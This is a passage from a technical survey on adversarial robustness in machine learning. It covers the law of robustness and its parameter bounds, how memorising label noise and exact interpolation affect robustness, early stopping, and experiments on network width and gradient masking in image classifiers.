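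To fit training data robustly, a classifier must give each point's label to the whole ball of radius ε around it, not just to the point itself. Gao and colleagues consider classes of classifiers that can do this for every set of n points more than 2ε apart, however the points are labelled. In d dimensions, such a class needs a VC dimension of at least order nd, while order n log n is enough if only the points themselves have to be fitted.

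The proof builds a set of about nd/2 points that any such class can label in every way. The points form n/2 clusters placed far apart. Each cluster contains d points, each shifted a tiny distance from the cluster's centre along a different axis. Whatever labels the points have, a flat surface through the centre separates the positive points from the negative ones. The surface of a ball is almost flat close up, so one ball of radius ε can hold all the cluster's positive points and another, on the other side, can hold all its negative ones. With two balls per cluster, there are n balls in total, so a class that can fit any n balls can give the nd/2 points any labels.

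With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd/2 is about 77 million. However, the model class must be able to robustly fit every arrangement of points, including those in which balls with opposite labels almost touch. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) examines how the number of parameters a ReLU network needs for robust fitting depends on the ratio of the balls' radius to the separation between the classes. When this ratio is small, robust fitting takes about as many parameters as ordinary fitting, and the number grows as the ratio rises.

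A VC dimension of 77 million doesn't always require 77 million parameters. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor, so a network with a few layers would need tens of millions of parameters, but an extremely deep one could reach it with far fewer. For ordinary fitting, about √n parameters are enough.

### The law of robustness

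Typical data might be easier to fit than the worst arrangement. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered n points placed at random on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with random labels of +1 and −1. They conjectured that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits such data almost always has a Lipschitz constant of at least

L ≥ c√(n/k)

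for some constant c. About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels, but the slope must then be of order √d. With n neurons, a network can fit them with a slope that doesn't grow with n or d. Neuron i computes 10 max(0, xᵢ·x − 0.9), which is 1 at its own training point and 0 at all the others, and the network adds these up with the right signs. Bubeck and colleagues proved only weaker versions of the conjecture.

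Each neuron has about d weights, so the number of parameters p is about kd, and √(n/k) is the same as √(nd/p). Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a bound of this form for almost any kind of model, including deep networks. Let v be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. If a model's mean squared error on the training data is at most v − τ, then with high probability

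L ≥ (τ/√v) × √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Even a model that knew the true average label for every input would have a training error of about v. A model that gets clearly below v must have memorised some of the noise.

About nd parameters are also enough for random points on a sphere. A sum of bumps, one centred on each training point, can fit any labels while keeping its slope moderate, and storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. This function has the same form as a narrow-kernel classifier. A kernel machine has only n coefficients per class, but it reaches the size the theorem requires if we also count the training inputs it stores.

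The bound still applies to a large network that is compressed afterwards. If only s of its weights are non-zero, s replaces p in the bound, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Why few smooth functions fit random labels

The proof begins with a single function f, chosen before anyone sees the data. In high dimensions, a function with a gentle slope has almost the same value at most inputs. Isoperimetry makes this precise:

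probability that |f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c is a constant that depends on the data distribution. To fit labels of +1 and −1, f has to be at least 1 away from its mean on every point of at least one class. If we ignore constants, the probability of that is about e^(−d/L²) for each such point, and about e^(−nd/L²) for the whole training set.

With N candidate functions instead of one, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large. That probability is still tiny unless L² is at least about nd/log N. A model with p adjustable parameters has infinitely many functions, but rounding each parameter to a fine grid leaves a finite set that closely approximates them all. The logarithm of that set's size is p, up to a logarithmic factor, and substituting p for log N gives a minimum L of about √(nd/p).

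### The assumptions behind the bound

The rounding step works only if the weights are bounded and small changes to them change the function only slightly. Bubeck and Sellke allow weights up to polynomial size in n and d. The law can fail if the weights are unbounded, and they construct a three-layer network in which the value of one very large parameter determines which suitable function is used from a very long list.

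*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture for two-layer ReLU networks, up to one logarithmic factor, however large the weights are. Each neuron bends the function along a flat surface, and bends on different surfaces can't cancel out. A limit on the function's slope therefore limits the size of every bend, so Shmalo can count functions instead of weight settings. Most of the conjecture remains open for smooth activation functions.

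Isoperimetry holds for high-dimensional Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, whose components could represent separate classes. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the same bound holds under a weaker kind of concentration, with heavier tails, if the model's complexity meets a certain condition.

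A classifier needs nd parameters to fit the data smoothly only if it memorises label noise. If two classes are far apart and every label is correct, a linear classifier with d + 1 parameters may fit every example with a gentle slope, however large n is. A model that leaves wrong labels unfitted also doesn't need nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they connect this with the success of early stopping against robust overfitting.

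### The numbers for CIFAR-10

The table shows √(nd/p) for CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000) at several model sizes, with all other factors left out. The last column shows the same quantity for data that vary in only 40 directions.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) with d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) with d = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 6.3 |
| 185,000 | 29 | 3.3 |
| 1 million | 12 | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.1 |

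The factor is about 55 for a model with one parameter per training image and falls to 1 at about 154 million parameters. It is 29 for the 185,000-parameter network that Galloway and colleagues trained with weight decay.

The figure of 154 million is not a reliable target, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and real images therefore vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If CIFAR-10 also had 40, the target would be 2 million. These estimates may not suit the theorem, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. For the digits, Bubeck and Sellke allow anything from 15 to 150.

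The noise level also matters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites a finding that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, that makes v about 0.13. For an exact fit, τ equals v, so the factor τ/√v is about 0.36, which reduces 55 to about 20.

The constants in the proof weaken the bound much further. For a finite set of N functions, Bubeck and Sellke's explicit result has log N in place of p and τ/(100√c) in front of the square root. Even with c = 1 and τ = 1, its largest possible value, the bound falls from 55 to 0.55. But any function that fits both labels on inputs of length 1 must have a slope of at least 1, because two such inputs are at most 2 apart and their labels differ by 2, so the proved bound adds nothing at this size. The true constant may be much better, but without knowing it, nobody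 can use the theorem to calculate a required model size.

In a comparison with experiments that they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that good robust models for ImageNet need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues respond that models with 10 to 100 million parameters can fit ImageNet robustly. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because withstanding perturbations up to one small size is a weaker requirement than having a gentle slope everywhere.

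### A gentle slope and a distant boundary

Even with the right constants, the theorem would give a size that is necessary but not sufficient. A network with 154 million parameters can represent both smooth and extremely steep fits, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth one.

A steep slope doesn't always mean a nearby boundary, either, as the narrow Gaussian bump showed. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so no similar law holds for the average slope. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to other losses but leaves open how it might apply to slopes near the data, which often give tighter guarantees.

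Bubeck and Sellke's bound is also difficult to apply to classifiers because it requires the scores to match labels of +1 and −1. A classifier only needs scores with the right sign, so rescaling them can make its slope as small as we like.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid these problems by replacing the slope with the average l2 distance to the boundary, the same quantity that Fawzi and colleagues used. They consider a finite set of N classifiers, with log N again playing the role of p and at least as large as n. Suppose that a classifier's training error is lower, by at least τ, than the best true error rate that any classifier in the set achieves. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the classes, its average distance to the boundary is then at most of the order of

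(1/τ) × √(p/(nd))

If p = n, the square root is 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10 images scaled to length 1. For the distance not to shrink as d grows, p must be of order nd.

This result comes the closest of these to describing adversarial examples. It gives only an upper limit on the distance, so a larger p allows robustness but does not guarantee it. The average also includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the result again applies only to classifiers that have memorised noise. A finite set is a natural description of quantised networks. Von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law for networks with continuous weights, but it uses a measure based on the margins between scores instead of the distance.

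### Other kinds of data

Wu and colleagues drop the isoperimetry assumption and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The bound then weakens from √(nd/p) to √(n/p), which is constant once p is about n. They infer that moderate overparameterisation may be enough for a robust fit, which may be true for some data. But the stronger bound still holds for distributions that satisfy isoperimetry, such as Gaussians, so these still need the extra factor of d in parameters. The two results are easiest to reconcile for data that vary in only a few directions, where the effective d is small.

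They also prove a bound that applies to every model, whatever its size:

L ≥ τ × n^(1/d)

up to a constant. If a ball contains enough points, some of them must be close together, at distances of around n^(−1/d), and noise gives many close neighbours different labels. Adding parameters can't help with that. For 50,000 images, n^(1/d) is only 1.004 with d = 3,072 and 1.3 with d = 40, but it reaches 3 with d = 10.

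Wu and colleagues suggest that discarding some of the training data may help when a dataset is very large for its dimension. These numbers give little support for doing so with images, since with 40 effective dimensions, discarding 90% of CIFAR-10 would lower the factor only from 1.3 to 1.2.

### From training inputs to new inputs

All these bounds assume a close fit to the training data, but a defender cares about new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem for the squared loss.

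Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L fits every training label exactly. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε can change its score at a training point by at most Lε, whether the label there is right or wrong, so its squared error on the training set under attack is at most L²ε². On new inputs, its average squared error is at least v, the variance of the label noise, even without an attack, because the noise is unpredictable. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and v = 0.13, the error is at most 0.01 on the training set under attack and at least 0.13 on new data.

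More and colleagues use this gap to derive new lower bounds on L. When they consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is again of order n^(1/d), as in Wu and colleagues' result. When they consider only functions whose loss under attack is small on average, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget. As n grows, it levels off at

L ≥ (√v − √(v − τ))/ε

which is 3.6 for an exact fit with v = 0.13 and ε = 0.1.

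This second bound probably doesn't apply to image datasets of ordinary size, because it requires τ to be larger than 2C/n^(1/d), where C is an uncalculated constant that depends on d. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, C would have to be below about 0.5 even at the highest possible noise level.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in either bound. More and colleagues note that it appears only under a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. Their results therefore don't show that a larger network will be more robust on new inputs.

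## When fitting the training data exactly reduces robustness

In benign overfitting, a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new inputs. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require data with far more input dimensions than training points.

A model can predict well on average and still predict badly under attack. It can store memorised noise in directions along which ordinary inputs rarely vary, but an attacker can change inputs along those directions. Most of the theory concerns regression, where any change in the prediction affects the error.

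### How memorised noise lengthens the weight vector

Suppose that the correct answer is w₀·x and a linear model predicts w·x, with an error of e = (w − w₀)·x. An l2 attack with budget ε can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖, while the correct answer stays at w₀·x. The shift adds to the existing error, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' feature-space formula, so the worst squared error is

(|e| + ε‖w‖)² = e² + 2ε|e|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

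The adversarial risk is the average of this quantity over all inputs, and the standard risk is the average of e². Hao and Zhang (2024) observe in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that the middle term is never larger than the other two combined. The adversarial risk therefore lies between the standard risk plus ε²‖w‖² and twice that sum, so a model with a tiny standard risk is still vulnerable if w is long.

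Fitting noise makes w longer. Ridge regression gives

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

where the rows of X are the training inputs. As λ goes to zero, this becomes the shortest w that fits every label. Suppose that the inputs vary strongly in a few directions, and that the rest of their variance, T in total, is spread thinly over a huge number of weak directions. The weak parts of different inputs are then almost perpendicular, so they add roughly T times the identity matrix to XXᵀ. Fitting n labels whose noise has variance σ² adds about nσ²/T to ‖w‖².

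For example, suppose there is one strong feature with variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and a million weak features with variance 0.00001 and true weights of 0, so that T is 10. With 1,000 training points and a noise variance of 0.1, memorising the noise adds about 10 to ‖w‖². This barely changes predictions on new inputs, because their weak parts are almost perpendicular to those of the training inputs, and the standard risk is only about 0.0003. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.1, or 3% of the length of a typical input, can raise the average squared error to about 0.12 by moving it along w. The same attack on the true function causes an error of 0.01.

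### Why a ridge penalty may not solve the problem

Hao and Zhang prove that this happens generally in linear regression when overfitting is benign. They assume that the number of strong directions is a vanishing fraction of n, that the remaining variance is spread over many more than n directions, and that the noise variance is much larger than T/n. As n grows, the standard risk of the shortest interpolating w goes to zero, while its adversarial risk goes to infinity at any fixed budget. The true function is robust because its weight vector has finite length.

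The noise is essential because without it, the shortest interpolating w is the projection of w₀ onto the space spanned by the training inputs, so it can't be longer than w₀.

A ridge penalty of strength λ shortens w. If λ is below T, the penalty changes little, because XXᵀ already contributes about T in every direction. If λ is more than n times the largest variance, the model learns so little that its standard risk no longer goes to zero. Between these extremes, the penalty removes noise from the weak directions, along with any real signal there. Under a further assumption that guarantees enough signal in those directions for this loss to matter, Hao and Zhang prove that, for every λ, either the adversarial risk goes to infinity or the standard risk becomes vastly larger than without a penalty.

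The theorem is narrower than Hao and Zhang's summary of it, which is that the two risks can't both be small. It compares the standard risk with that of the unpenalised model, which is itself going to zero, so a standard risk many times larger could still be small. In the example above, λ = 30 raises the standard risk fivefold, to 0.0016, but cuts the adversarial risk from 0.12 to 0.025, which most designers would gladly accept. That example has no signal in its weak directions, though, so it doesn't satisfy the extra assumption. Hao and Zhang also note that if the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, a model that uses only the leading directions can do well on both measures.

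### Classifiers that memorise wrong labels and stay robust

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, for a model in which the two classes are clouds of points centred on μ and −μ and a small share of the labels is wrong. They prove that adversarial training can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still bring the error under attack close to the share of wrong labels, which is about the best any classifier can do. The result requires the number of dimensions d to be at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of training examples, and the attack budget to be smaller than the margin. For l2 attacks, the length of μ must also grow faster than d^(1/4).

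A small example shows how this is possible. It has 50 training points in 10,000 dimensions, five of them mislabelled, with ‖μ‖ = 10 and noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. The first step of ordinary gradient descent from zero gives a w proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. This w already fits the wrong labels, because a mislabelled point's own term adds about 10,100 to its score in favour of the wrong label, and the other 49 points together subtract only about 4,100.

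Yet each class centre is about 4.9 from the boundary, and the inputs vary along w with a standard deviation of 1. Fewer than one new input in a million falls on the wrong side. An l2 attack with a budget of 1 raises the proportion to about 4 in 100,000.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 50 training points, 10% of them wrongly labelled. Training error was zero throughout. When ‖μ‖ grew like d^0.3 or d^0.4, the error under attack fell towards 10% as the dimension d increased. When it grew like d^0.2, the error fell at first and then rose. The attacks were small, with budgets of 0.1 for l2 and 0.01 for l-infinity.

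Hao and Zhang attribute the difference from their own result to the low noise level that Chen and colleagues assume. The papers' different error measures probably matter too, because squared error counts every shift in the prediction, whereas a classifier fails only if the shift changes the sign of its score. The classes also move further apart as the dimension grows, while the attacker's l2 budget stays the same. Adversarial training is probably not the main reason, because the w in the example was already robust after ordinary training.

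The large distances between points also limit the harm from wrong labels. In the earlier example of training points along a line, one wrong label made all the inputs near it vulnerable. Two random inputs in the 10,000-dimensional example are typically about 140 apart, so an attacker who can move an input by at most 1 can't bring it close to a mislabelled training point.

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a simplified transformer, a network that uses attention to weigh different parts of an image. But all the labels in their data are correct, so "overfitting" means only that the training loss under attack is close to zero. The result doesn't show that a transformer can memorise wrong labels safely.

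### Interpolation can hurt even without noise

Fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when the labels are perfectly accurate. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study this in linear regression with more dimensions than training points. They allow only attacks perpendicular to the true weight vector w₀, so the correct answer doesn't change.

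Let a be the amount by which w falls short of w₀ along the direction of w₀, and let b be the length of the part of w perpendicular to it. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction, the standard risk is a² + b², and the attack raises it to

a² + (1 + ε²)b² + ε√(8/π) × b√(a² + b²)

Under attack, b adds more to the risk than a does. A ridge penalty increases a and reduces b, and with many dimensions b falls faster than a rises. Adversarial risk is lowest with a positive penalty, even though standard risk is lowest with none.

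The benefit of a ridge penalty depends on the ratio of dimensions to training points. If ‖w₀‖ is 1 and there are twice as many dimensions as training points, their formulas give the interpolating model an adversarial risk of 0.77 at a budget of 0.4, and the best ridge penalty lowers it only to 0.75. With eight times as many dimensions as points, the interpolating model's adversarial risk is 1.09, worse than the risk of 1 from always predicting zero. The harm from interpolating is limited, unlike in Hao and Zhang's setting, because w can't be longer than w₀ when there is no noise.

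Donhauser and colleagues found that regularisation mattered more in classification. They trained logistic regression adversarially on 1,000 noiseless points in 8,000 dimensions, with an l-infinity budget of 0.1. A ridge penalty and early stopping each improved accuracy, both with and without an attack. This is compatible with the earlier theorem that very weak regularisation gives the most robust classifier on separable data, because that theorem concerns attacks on the training points. The classifier with the largest margin on those points need not have the largest margin on new inputs.

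### Interpolation in a fixed number of dimensions

These results depend on linear models and particular ways of choosing among exact fits. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, instead ask how well any interpolating method can do, whatever its architecture or training algorithm. They keep the number of dimensions d fixed and assume that the true function has smoothness β. Without the requirement to interpolate, the best achievable adversarial risk is of order

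ε^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

The first term reflects how much the true function can change within the range of the attacker's perturbations, and the second is the usual error in learning the function from n noisy points.

Exact interpolation adds a third term to the risk. An attacker with budget ε can reach around nεᵈ training points from a typical input. The model reproduces the noisy label at each of these points, so the attacker moves to the one where the noise is largest. The extra risk is of order nεᵈ when nεᵈ is small. Once nεᵈ stops shrinking, the risk no longer converges to zero, and when nεᵈ is large, the risk grows like log(nεᵈ).

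With 10,000 points spread evenly over a unit square and an l2 budget of 0.05, an attacker can reach about 79 training points. The largest noise value among them is typically about 2.7 standard deviations. With a million points, the attacker can reach about 7,900, and the largest value is typically 3.9 standard deviations. More data therefore makes an interpolating model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

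Their one-dimensional simulations show how much an exact fit can increase the error. The table gives the median squared error for 80 training points with a noise variance of 0.5.

| Method | Fit to the training labels | No attack | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths over the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted at the training points | Within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
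| Same, adjusted at the training points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| One nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

A singular kernel is infinitely high at zero distance, which forces the prediction to match each training label. Without an attack, a local polynomial with this kernel was almost as accurate as an ordinary one, but its error under attack was about five times as large. On another function, with an attack budget of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points cut the ordinary polynomial's error from 0.19 to 0.12 but raised the singular kernel's error from 1.2 to 2.2.

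Peng and Yang found the worst attack by searching a dense grid, which is practical in one dimension. In higher dimensions, a gradient attack could easily miss spikes this narrow, and the model would look robust because of gradient masking.

The best rate can be restored only by allowing the model to miss labels by an amount of order √(log n). This is about the size of the largest noise value in the training set, so a model allowed to miss by that much hardly interpolates at all.

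A neural network trained to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower showed the same pattern. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its error on unaltered test inputs rose by 14%, while its error under an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.3 to 3.0. The error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 and the error on unaltered inputs at epoch 30, so stopping at epoch 30 would have been slightly too late for the best robustness.

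### What early stopping restores

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves that early stopping can recover the best rate for certain very wide networks. When a network is wide enough, its weights barely change during training, and it behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Training longer then has much the same effect as lowering the ridge penalty.

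They assume that the true function has smoothness s, defined slightly differently from β, with s greater than d/2. If training stops at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), the adversarial risk is of order

ε^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. If training continues beyond n^(1+6/d) and nεᵈ goes to infinity, the risk is at least of order log(nεᵈ).

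With d = 5, s = 3 and 10,000 training points, and ignoring constants, the recommended stopping time is about 150. The proof that the network has become vulnerable applies only after a time of about 600 million. The theorems leave a wide gap between these two times, so a designer can't use them to work out how long training can continue before the network becomes vulnerable.

Hou and colleagues simulated the wide-network limit on two artificial datasets and one dataset of diabetes patients. On all three, the adversarial risk fell and then rose again. It rose drastically on the one-dimensional data but levelled off on the five-dimensional and diabetes data.

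Changing the kernel doesn't remove the need to stop training early. Adding a very narrow spike to the NTK lets the network interpolate noisy labels and still converge to the true function on average, but Hou and colleagues prove that its adversarial risk goes to infinity. They also tried averaging the trained network's predictions over randomly shifted inputs and discarding extreme values, which kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other datasets.

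### The number of random features

The results so far vary how closely a model fits its data. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, vary the number of parameters. Their model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed:

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ s(vⱼ·x)

Here s is a ReLU shifted to have an average of zero, the vⱼ are N random directions, and training adjusts only the N weights θⱼ. This lets the number of parameters vary independently of the number of input dimensions, whereas the two are equal in a linear model. The labels come from a linear function with weights of length 1, plus noise. Hassani and Javanmard train the model adversarially against l2 attacks and calculate its exact error in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion.

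Without an attack, the error is lowest when the number of features is infinite, but under attack, adding features often increases the error. With three training points per dimension and no label noise, the lowest error at attack budgets up to 0.5 occurs at a finite number of features, somewhat above the number of training points. With 100 or 1,000 training points per dimension and a budget of 0.1, the error can rise with the number of features over the whole range.

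At budgets of 1 and above, the trained model does worse than always predicting zero, however many features it has. Hassani and Javanmard find this surprising, but even the true linear function does no better than predicting zero at a budget of 1, because the attack can shift its output by 1, the standard deviation of the noiseless labels. The results at these budgets therefore give little evidence about the effect of the number of features, and those at small budgets are more informative.

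Experiments by Yadav and colleagues seem to show the opposite. They used random features to approximate kernel classifiers on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. Models with Gaussian features became steadily more robust as the number of features grew. Results for Laplacian features varied widely, and adding features did not consistently help when the training loss was squared error.

Yadav and colleagues attribute part of this variability to the heavy-tailed distribution that generates the Laplacian features. The random directions vⱼ are occasionally extremely long, and a feature with a long vⱼ responds steeply to small input changes. A few such features can therefore have a large effect on robustness.

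These experiments don't test Hassani and Javanmard's claim, because Yadav and colleagues trained their models without adversarial training, and to classify real images rather than to fit a noisy linear function. With few features, the model is a rough approximation of the kernel classifier, and random errors in that approximation can bend the decision boundary towards the data. Adding features reduces these errors, so robustness may rise simply because the model is approaching a kernel classifier that was already fairly robust. Testing whether the theoretical effect appears in this setting would require adversarial training at each feature count on the same data.

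### How this fits with the need for many parameters

Under the law of robustness, a model needs many parameters to fit noisy labels with a gentle slope. Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving the idea that overparameterisation with benign overfitting improves robustness. Their result doesn't contradict the law, which doesn't guarantee that training will find a fit with a gentle slope.

In *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, Dohmatob (2021) studies models trained on noisy labels, with inputs of length 1, whose training error is well below the noise level. He measures their robustness by the root-mean-square size of the input gradient, where a larger gradient means less robustness. Up to logarithmic factors, the gradient is at least of order √n for linear models and for random-features models whose width is proportional to d. For finite NTK models with k hidden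 units, where k is also proportional to d, it is at least of order √(n/k).

All three agree with the law's formula, √(nd/p), where p is the number of parameters. A linear model has p = d, so the formula gives √n however many parameters are added. A random-features model of width proportional to d also stays at order √n, whereas a finite NTK model has about kd parameters and can have a gentler slope. But in infinitely wide random-features and NTK models, the slope is still at least of order √n when d is larger than n. The law would allow a very smooth fit because these models have unlimited parameters, but their kernels can't produce one.

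Hassani and Javanmard reconcile the results differently. They suggest that a robust model may be unable to fit the training data exactly, in which case the law does not apply to it.

When training points are dense, a model that memorises noisy labels is vulnerable to adversarial examples even if it is smooth. Peng and Yang's lower bound applies to every interpolating model, regardless of its smoothness or number of parameters, because an attacker only has to move an input to a training point with a noisy label.

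## Network size in image classifiers

A large network can represent a smoother fit than a small one, but training may not find it. Researchers usually enlarge an image classifier by widening it, which means adding units to each layer or, in a convolutional network, filters. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments below use CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

### Width under ordinary training

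In 2017, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider. They trained each in three ways. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Training | Network | Clean | One-step attack | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| On one-step attacks | Standard | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
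| On one-step attacks | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| On PGD attacks | Standard | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| On PGD attacks | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

With ordinary training, the wide network did better against both attacks, but its 3.5% accuracy against PGD is close to no protection. Extra width also did not fix the weakness of training on one-step attacks. Both networks learned to resist the one-step attack but failed completely against PGD.

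In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) repeated the ordinary-training part with 26 small convolutional networks, each with between about 10,000 and a million parameters, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose with size and then levelled off, although some large networks were less robust than smaller ones. The main plots average clean and robust accuracy together, so a network could score higher just by making fewer mistakes on unaltered images. When Borji divided each network's results by its clean accuracy, the trend weakened but didn't disappear.

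Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a more careful test in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. They took a fully connected network and a convolutional network for MNIST and a residual network for CIFAR-10, and trained each at ten widths without changing its depth. They trained for 1,000 epochs, kept the version with the best validation accuracy, and attacked 1,000 test images with PGD at a range of budgets. In all three families, the largest networks had markedly lower error rates under attack than the smallest. Robustness kept improving even after extra parameters stopped improving clean accuracy, which partly answers the objection to Borji's plots.

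Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the attack was working. AutoAttack gave the same ordering as PGD, and six automated tests for known attack failures found none. Their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant did not meaningfully decrease with network size. A lower estimate, from gradients at randomly shifted test images, fell as robustness rose in two of the three families. But they didn't divide these gradients by the gap between the class scores, so the fall is weak evidence of robustness.

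### An advantage that nearly vanished

Ordinary training can make a wide network look more robust than it is. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained networks with four convolutional and two fully connected layers at several widths, with the same weight decay. Under PGD with an l2 budget of 1.0, a network 16 times as wide as the smallest had a robust accuracy 10.14 percentage points higher. After they corrected the attack for two common failures, the difference fell to 0.41 points.

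The more important failure was a cross-entropy loss close to zero, the form of gradient masking that comes from large scores. Lee and Chandrakasan avoided it by treating the second most likely class as the attacker's target. The loss for that class is large, so its gradient is usable. The other correction was to replace ReLU and max-pooling units with smooth approximations when computing gradients, because a perturbation can switch these units on or off and make the original gradient misleading.

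The same problem appeared when a large WideResNet was pruned by repeatedly removing weights and retraining what was left. Without weight decay, robust accuracy under the uncorrected attack fell by more than 25 points as the network shrank, which would suggest that robustness needs a lot of parameters. Under the corrected attack, it fell by less than 1 point. With weight decay, pruning instead raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points under the uncorrected attack, but by less than 0.4 under the corrected one.

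The 0.41-point result doesn't rule out a benefit from width at smaller budgets. On an ordinarily trained WideResNet, the corrected attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.12% at an l2 budget of 0.5. At the full budget of 1.0, nearly every image was probably vulnerable at every width, so there was little room for a difference. Gupta and colleagues also tested smaller budgets, and AutoAttack includes losses that don't vanish when the scores are large. The two studies are compatible if width moves the boundary slightly further from the data, but not far enough to matter at larger budgets. The rise from 0.8% to 3.5% in Mądry and colleagues' experiment is harder to trust because they measured it using PGD on the cross-entropy loss without the correction.

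Adversarially trained networks are much less prone to this error. At a budget of 4/255, the corrections lowered one such network's robust accuracy only from 65.6% to 64.8%.

### Why small networks fail under adversarial training

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny convolutional network, with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under adversarial training with PGD at a budget of 0.3, they gave every image the same label.

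Part of the explanation is that a boundary that avoids every allowed perturbation may need more bends than a small network can represent.

The training loss explains why the network gives up completely instead of settling for a partly robust boundary. A network that gives each of ten equally common digits a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or 2.30, and no attack can raise it. Compare a network that the attack fools on 40% of images, leaving the correct digit a probability of 0.001, while on the other 60% the correct digit keeps a probability of 0.9. Its average loss under attack is

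0.4 × 6.91 + 0.6 × 0.11 = 2.83

Adversarial training favours a network that is useless as a classifier, but a larger network can avoid this outcome by reducing the share of images on which the attack fools it, or at least its confidence in its mistakes.

A trained robust network doesn't necessarily use all its capacity. Mądry and colleagues inspected a robust MNIST network with 32 filters in its first layer and found that only three were active. Each had a single non-zero weight, so it simply rescaled the image, and it set every pixel below some threshold to zero. Because the background of MNIST digits is mostly black, this removes small changes to it. They also tried building such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled it on every test image. The extra filters may therefore help training find a robust solution even if the solution doesn't need them,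 although later layers could still need the extra capacity.

On CIFAR-10, the standard network was already large enough to learn under adversarial training. Making it ten times wider raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. Under attack, the standard network still correctly classified 55% of the images it had classified correctly without the attack, compared with 52% for the wide network.

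### Clean accuracy and stability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, explain this pattern by splitting robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify an image correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change the prediction. Perturbation stability is their term for the share of images that meet the second requirement, whether or not the prediction is correct.

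Their training loss has a term for each requirement:

clean loss + λ × (loss under attack − clean loss)

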